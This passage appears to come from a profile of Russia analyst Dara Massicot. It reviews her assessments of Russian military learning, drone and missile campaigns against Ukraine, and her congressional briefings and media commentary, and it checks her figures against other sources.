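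The essay is more specific about faulty equipment. Inspectors found defects in 30 per cent of the electronic warfare systems they checked, most often poor circuits. According to the Russian journal Military Thought, malfunctions caused 60 to 70 per cent of electronic warfare failures between 2022 and 2024, and Ukrainian fire caused 30 to 40 per cent. A military has little reason to invent such figures about itself, so they are fairly good evidence that it was looking for its own faults. Massicot has no comparable figures for how far it has fixed them.

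Massicot describes how Russia responded to such problems. The Ministry of Defence relaxed its rules to shorten development times, and companies sent specialists into occupied Ukraine to repair equipment and see how it performed. In 2024 she had reported that military start-ups struggled to find early investment and to get contracts from the state firms that dominate the industry. Andrei Belousov, Shoigu's successor as defence minister, worked to connect the two sides, and by 2025 start-ups were selling to the military. The ministry also created Rubikon, an elite drone unit that experiments with tactics, and the results shape how other drone units train.

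The Russian military also gave lieutenants two extra months of instruction in subjects such as drone use, navigation and tactical medicine. Some junior officers began learning to decide for themselves how to reach an objective, a considerable change in an army used to detailed orders from above.

Russia had most trouble with the last of the five steps. Officials had recommended an overhaul of quality control, but it had not happened. Russian research on combat medicine had advanced considerably, yet HIV infections among frontline soldiers were surging, partly because field hospitals reused syringes. Volunteers were learning suitable tactics but went to the front after too little training, and some training centres still taught outdated material. On discipline, Massicot thought the military was struggling to learn at all. Some commanders punished soldiers by tying them to trees or leaving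 them in open pits. She had written about the same neglect of soldiers in 2022 and now saw it as one reason Russia did less well than its numbers and equipment would suggest.

Massicot's discussion of unmanned systems and artificial intelligence (AI) in the essay is mostly a report of Russian views. Russian military experts expect unmanned systems to become the most important weapons of the century, and they envision swarms of autonomous drones and drones that mimic birds or insects. They value AI because it could help commanders decide faster by processing battlefield data quickly, and they fear that opponents with better tools would overwhelm their own officers. They are studying how Russia could introduce AI tools for command decisions, and weapons that use AI, by the early 2030s. The military is also exploring uses of AI in hypersonic missiles, air defence and drones. Massicot judges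 that investment remains relatively modest, which limits what Russia can do in the near term. At the April 2026 event she said that Russian strategists were worried about falling behind the United States and China, and that Russia would probably try to manage this by working with China.

Massicot expects the Russian military's learning to intensify once the war ends. She concedes that its record is poor. By her account, the knowledge gained in Afghanistan and Syria stayed with the small groups who had fought there, and funding and political support for reform collapsed in the 1990s. She thinks today's leadership and finances make the period after the Second World War a better comparison.

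### Her argument and the events of 2026

In October 2025 Massicot expected larger drone attacks, more missiles getting through Ukraine's defences and a deadlier zone behind the front, which she estimated was then ten miles (16 kilometres) deep. She did not expect these changes to bring Russia a dramatic breakthrough.

Most of this proved correct. In August 2026, after a trip to Ukraine, she described a "kill zone" of 20 to 30 kilometres in *Is the Russia-Ukraine War Vibe Shift Real?* (Massicot, Miller and Weiss, 2026). Russia was still attacking with infantry at high cost, and its ballistic missile campaign against Kyiv and other large cities was growing. However, these events reflect the war in general more than Russian learning. Both sides' drones had widened the kill zone, and Russia was pressing its missile attacks because Kyiv had run out of interceptors for its Patriot air defences.

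Other developments fit her essay less well. She had written that Ukraine's advantage in innovation was eroding, and that Russian jamming and missile defences had made it harder to hit command centres, stockpiles and supply lines. From April 2026 Ukraine struck Russian logistics behind the front and attacked energy and defence plants deep inside Russia, much as the "strike" part of the 2024 plan had recommended. Andrew Weiss, a Carnegie colleague who took part in the August conversation, said that Russia had no counter in place. Kofman wrote in June that cheap one-way attack drones with automated targeting were "wreaking havoc" on Russian logistics, and that Russia was losing air defence systems much faster than earlier in the war. He also estimated that each side usually takes three or four months to copy the other's tactics or technology, which is about how long the Ukrainian campaign had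 lasted by mid-August.

Overall, Kofman described a Russian military that was visibly struggling on the battlefield. New assault troops often had no more than two weeks of training, and commanders were sending them forward one or two at a time. Many of the officers who knew how to run a large offensive were dead. Even so, he quoted Massicot's account of the learning system with approval and expected Russia to be able to pose a major threat again within five to seven years. He thought the Russians were slower than the Ukrainians to invent new tactics but good at spreading them across a large force. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, had made a similar comparison in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* after two years of war.

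To explain why the Russian military has a learning system but still gets poor results, Massicot said in April that it was "learning and thinking in numbers and algorithms back in Moscow" while living through a brutal war at the front. This is plausible, and her essay had already documented the gap between Moscow and the front. But it makes her argument hard to disprove, because she can attribute improvements to the learning system and failures to poor implementation. A better test would be whether particular recommendations reached the troops and changed their results, and she has published little evidence of this.

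Kofman also argues that an army can learn the wrong lesson. Before the war, Russia had created joint headquarters to coordinate its services. It failed to use them as intended, then abolished them and gave control back to the services, which in his view left its forces less integrated than before. Massicot had warned in 2024 that false reporting and political sensitivities could distort Russia's study of the war.

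*Beyond Lessons Learned*, a study from the Egmont Institute in Brussels, places the limit on Russian learning higher up, at the political level. It presents a "hybrid learning system" as Russia's most important military innovation since 2022. Volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers work alongside the official research bodies on which Massicot concentrates, and together they shorten the time between combat and reform. However, a "political ceiling" prevents the system from correcting Russia's strategy. This would explain how an army can keep improving its drone tactics while its leaders persist with a costly war that it is not winning. The study supports Massicot's main point, but it is only partly independent evidence because, like her, it relies largely on Russian military writing.

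According to Massicot, Russia's partners are also benefiting. At the April event she said that China was interested in how Russia disperses its supplies and handles mass casualties, although she was unsure whether Russia was sharing how to defeat Western air defences. She also said that North Korea was receiving sensitive missile technology in return for artillery support. On weaker evidence, she assumed that Russia and Iran were learning from each other, because Iranian strikes on radars and communications at American bases resembled Russian targeting in Ukraine.

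In August, Russia's central military problem was still that its army could not gather enough troops and vehicles for a large attack without drones spotting them. Massicot had said in April that the army wanted to fix this first after the war. Shortly before the August conversation, Ukraine had defeated an assault by roughly a battalion, with 20 or 30 tanks and other armoured vehicles. Massicot thought that several much larger attacks at once might cause Ukraine trouble, but that Russia could not assemble the forces before Ukrainian fire hit them. She saw nothing likely to change this for either side in the following six months, to February 2027.

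## Briefing Congress and speaking to the public

On 24 July 2025, Massicot spoke about Ukraine's air defences at a Helsinki Commission briefing in Washington. The commission, formally the US Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, is an independent government body with seats for 18 members of Congress and three executive branch officials. It monitors whether the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe keep their commitments, especially on human rights.

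The event was a public, on-the-record briefing rather than a formal hearing. The Helsinki Commission's *Intercepting Terror* (2025), the official transcript, lists commission staff and three speakers as present but no members of Congress. A policy fellow moderated, and interns and think-tank staff in the audience asked several of the questions. The transcript's title page labels the event a "briefing", but the Government Publishing Office files the transcript as a joint House and Senate hearing, and the commission's web page lists the speakers as witnesses.

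The other speakers were Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, defence attaché at the Ukrainian embassy, and John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Russia had just stepped up its night attacks on Ukrainian cities. United Nations monitors had counted 232 civilians killed and 1,343 injured in June, the worst month in three years.

### Russia's air campaign

Massicot said Russia had become much better at overwhelming air defences. It launched different types of missile from aircraft, ships and the ground in several locations, and timed them to reach the target within minutes of one another. It could not do this in 2022. Some missiles doubled back or circled a city before striking, and some released chaff or flares to confuse the defenders.

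She said the salvos ranged from 30 missiles to more than 150, though the largest were rare. Kremenetskyi counted 160 missiles in the first 22 days of July, so one salvo at the top of her range would have matched three weeks of launches. Ukrainian crews were getting better at stopping cruise missiles, but ballistic missiles were harder to stop. Massicot said Russia had noticed this and was expanding ballistic missile production, which is consistent with its growing ballistic missile campaign in 2026.

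Russian engineers had also made the one-way attack drones faster and given them dark paint and a coating meant to make them harder to detect. Some climbed and dropped sharply just before impact to throw off Ukrainian gunners. Others flew along the border in Belarusian airspace until the last moment, or mapped the positions of air defence teams for later strikes. Kremenetskyi added that many now flew above two kilometres, out of reach of the machine guns Ukraine mounts on pickup trucks.

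Massicot said that attacks had grown from 100 drones a day in January to "500–700 on average". The attaché's figures give a lower daily average. He had counted 5,635 drones so far in July, apparently including decoys, or about 256 a day if the count ended on 22 July and 235 if it ran to the day of the briefing.

Her range does fit the heaviest nights. Kremenetskyi's highest figures for a single night were 506 drones in June and 723 in July. He said Russia typically sent up to 100 drones a day for three or four days while it stockpiled more for a much larger strike. Three or four days at 100 and one at 700 average 220 to 250 a day, close to the rate his July total implies. Kofman's estimate of Russian drone production in 2025, roughly 190 a day, also makes a sustained rate of 500 implausible.

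Massicot may have meant the typical size of a large attack. Ukraine needs the average to plan how many interceptors it will use in a month, and the peak to plan how many it must have ready on one night. She was right that the attacks were growing quickly, since even 235 a day was more than double her January figure.

Closer to the front, she said, drones had made most kinds of movement very difficult within 30 kilometres of the line on either side. In her October essay she put the deadly zone at about half that depth. The two figures may measure different things, since movement can be difficult well beyond the area where it is usually fatal. She singled out Russian drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, in wide use since 2024. The operator steers them through the cable instead of by radio, so jamming does not cut the connection. She thought Ukraine was catching up quickly with these drones.

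Russian drone crews were hunting civilians in the city of Kherson, a practice Massicot said people called a "human safari". They had attacked people carrying groceries, women on bicycles and a toddler in a playpen. She dated the harassment to Russia's withdrawal from the city in late 2022. She quoted a UN commission of inquiry, which had concluded in May 2025 that the drone attacks were crimes against humanity and war crimes, and were mainly meant to spread terror. She warned that the same could happen elsewhere along the front, even during a ceasefire, unless a settlement included safeguards.

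She was more careful about the intent behind missile strikes. She said she had no access to Russian target lists and was inferring from three years of observation that Russia made no adequate effort to limit civilian harm. She also said that civilian buildings appeared at times to be the target.

### Why the Russian air force stays back

Ukraine did not have enough air defences to cover the whole country, but those it had intercepted most missiles. Massicot pointed out that they also kept Russian fighter aircraft at a distance, a benefit that interception rates do not measure. Russian commanders tolerate heavy losses of soldiers but are very cautious with fighter aircraft. As long as Patriots and similar Western systems threatened those aircraft, the air force released glide bombs, which have wings and guidance kits, from 30 to 70 kilometres away.

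She saw no easy way for Ukraine to counter the glide bombs. Ukraine could move its launchers forward to reach the aircraft, but Russian reconnaissance had improved, and a Patriot team that stayed too long near the front risked being hit by an Iskander ballistic missile. The best option was to attack the air bases, but Russia had already moved many of its fighters out of missile range.

By February 2023, Massicot was concerned that Russia might exhaust Ukraine's air defences with Shahed drones or missile salvos. She wrote in her Senate testimony that month that Russia's air force could then return to the war on a larger scale. Her argument gives Western governments a reason to keep supplying interceptors even when many drones get through. It is easier to test than many of her broader claims, because Russian aircraft should fly deeper into Ukraine if the defences fail.

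### What she recommended

Massicot agreed with Kremenetskyi that destroying the ships, bombers and ground launchers that fire Russian missiles would be one of the most efficient ways to reduce the attacks, though difficult. Her example was Operation Spider Web, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers at their bases in June 2025. Hardie went further, proposing American Tomahawk missiles so that Ukraine could also hit drone factories more than 1,000 kilometres away.

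Ukraine would still have to shoot down attack drones, so Massicot recommended "more effective or purpose-built interceptors". She did not discuss their price, though cost is a large part of the problem. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Conflict in Ukraine* (2023), she had recalled that Ukraine at first used surface-to-air missiles against Shaheds, which risked quickly using up its supply, and later turned to anti-aircraft guns.

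She also urged the United States to learn from Ukrainian crews. She had met air defence teams in Ukraine and watched them work, and she said they were getting more out of American equipment than its makers had thought possible. In one case she described, Russia had done something new and unexpected. US rules keep military personnel and most defence civilians out of forward areas in Ukraine, so American specialists worked on the problem remotely with the Ukrainians and solved it. Massicot withheld the details, so outsiders cannot check the account. As she understood it, this kind of cooperation had also helped American forces intercept Iranian missiles fired at Al Udeid, their base in Qatar.

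The visits give her a direct view of only the Ukrainian side, so for the Russian side she relies largely on what Russians write, which she can read in the original. She told the commission that Russians writing in defence publications had admitted to serious problems in their country's air defences, including friendly fire and trouble engaging Ukrainian drones that flew in certain ways. She described these as lasting weaknesses that Ukraine could exploit. The Ukrainian strikes deep inside Russia from April 2026 support her assessment, at least in part.

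Her warning about Western industry also held up. She said Russia knew how slowly the West produced air defence systems and wanted to convince Western countries that they could never make enough. By the following summer the shortage was acute. On 4 July, Zelensky appealed to European and North American parliamentarians for more interceptors, according to the President of Ukraine's *Ukraine Critically Needs Patriot Interceptors* (2026). Later that month, Chatham House's *Ukraine needs help against Russian missiles now. What more can allies do?* (2026) reported that Russia was producing missiles and drones faster than Ukraine could deploy interceptors. Recent Western pledges would not deliver more interceptors for years.

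### Questions she left to others

An audience member at the Helsinki Commission asked how long Russia could keep raising drone production and how secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies that trade with Russia, would affect it. Massicot expected production to keep rising slowly. She said the Kremlin was willing to take money from the rest of its budget, but not to spend so much that it threatened its political control, and that China was supplying components and machine tools. She said she was "not equipped to answer" the question about sanctions and left it to Hardie.

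She had drawn similar limits at the Senate hearing on 28 February 2023, where senators questioned her alongside Angela Stent, a Russia scholar at Georgetown University, and Keith Kellogg, a retired general. When a senator asked whether the United States would run out of munitions after two weeks of war with China, Massicot said she did not have enough information, while Kellogg rejected the estimate outright. She also declined to say whether an Alaskan oil project would help national security, though the other two witnesses said it would.

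Massicot said she did not know whether China would arm Russia, but that Russia's most urgent need was artillery shells. She added that Chinese satellite and other reconnaissance would help Russia close a gap with Ukraine.

The hearing took place during a debate over whether to send American F-16 fighters to Ukraine. Kellogg wanted to provide everything that might help. Massicot cautioned that the United States could supply aircraft but not "Western air power", which also requires support such as spare parts and logistics staff. She asked what Ukraine might have to go without in the near term if its partners put money into jets, and left the decision to the senators. She added that Ukrainian troops facing repeated infantry assaults also needed simpler things, such as small-arms ammunition, mortars and morphine.

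One figure in her answers now looks too low. She repeated press rumours that Iran and Russia might jointly build "a few hundred" Shahed drones in Russia. By July 2025, Russia was launching that many about every two days, according to the attaché's count. Massicot had made clear that the figure came from the press, but she did not suggest that output might grow far beyond it.

According to the transcript, Massicot also told the senators that she was working in the Pentagon in 2014, when Russia first invaded Ukraine. Her published biographies don't mention this. She said that American intelligence collection before the 2022 attack, and the government's response to it, were very different from what she had seen in 2014.

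### Press, podcasts and social media

Massicot has made most of her public comments outside Congress, including remarks to The New York Times before the full-scale invasion. She warned of "dark times and a humanitarian catastrophe" in a tweet on the evening the invasion began.

In the June 2022 interview with RAND, she said she was watching whether Moscow would try to end that phase of the war sooner by annexing parts of Ukraine. The annexation came that autumn, but the fighting continued. She also described an intercepted call in which a Russian soldier apparently asked his wife to keep their son out of the army. "If that's true", she said, it was a warning to Russia's leaders about the damage they had done to their professional force.

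Massicot made several appearances within a week around the first anniversary of the invasion. On 23 February 2023 she joined an online panel on American goals and risks in Ukraine for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy. The next day her employer, RAND, released a podcast interview with her, *Russia's War in Ukraine Reaches the One-Year Mark* (2023). The Council on Foreign Relations event and the Senate hearing took place in the same period. Defense Priorities invited her back in December 2024 to discuss whether Donald Trump would prolong or end the war.

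Massicot's most regular outlet has been War on the Rocks, where she first joined Kofman and Ryan Evans, the site's founder, for the May 2022 discussion of what specialists had got wrong. The three recorded at least four more conversations in 2025, on 5 May, 22 August, 15 October and 23 December. On 5 May they discussed whether the war would continue despite Trump's diplomacy, and the August conversation came a week after his meeting with Putin in Alaska. In October she also appeared on the Foreign Affairs podcast.

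The repeated format lets listeners follow how her assessments change over a year. But she and Kofman work together closely, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between analysts who work separately.
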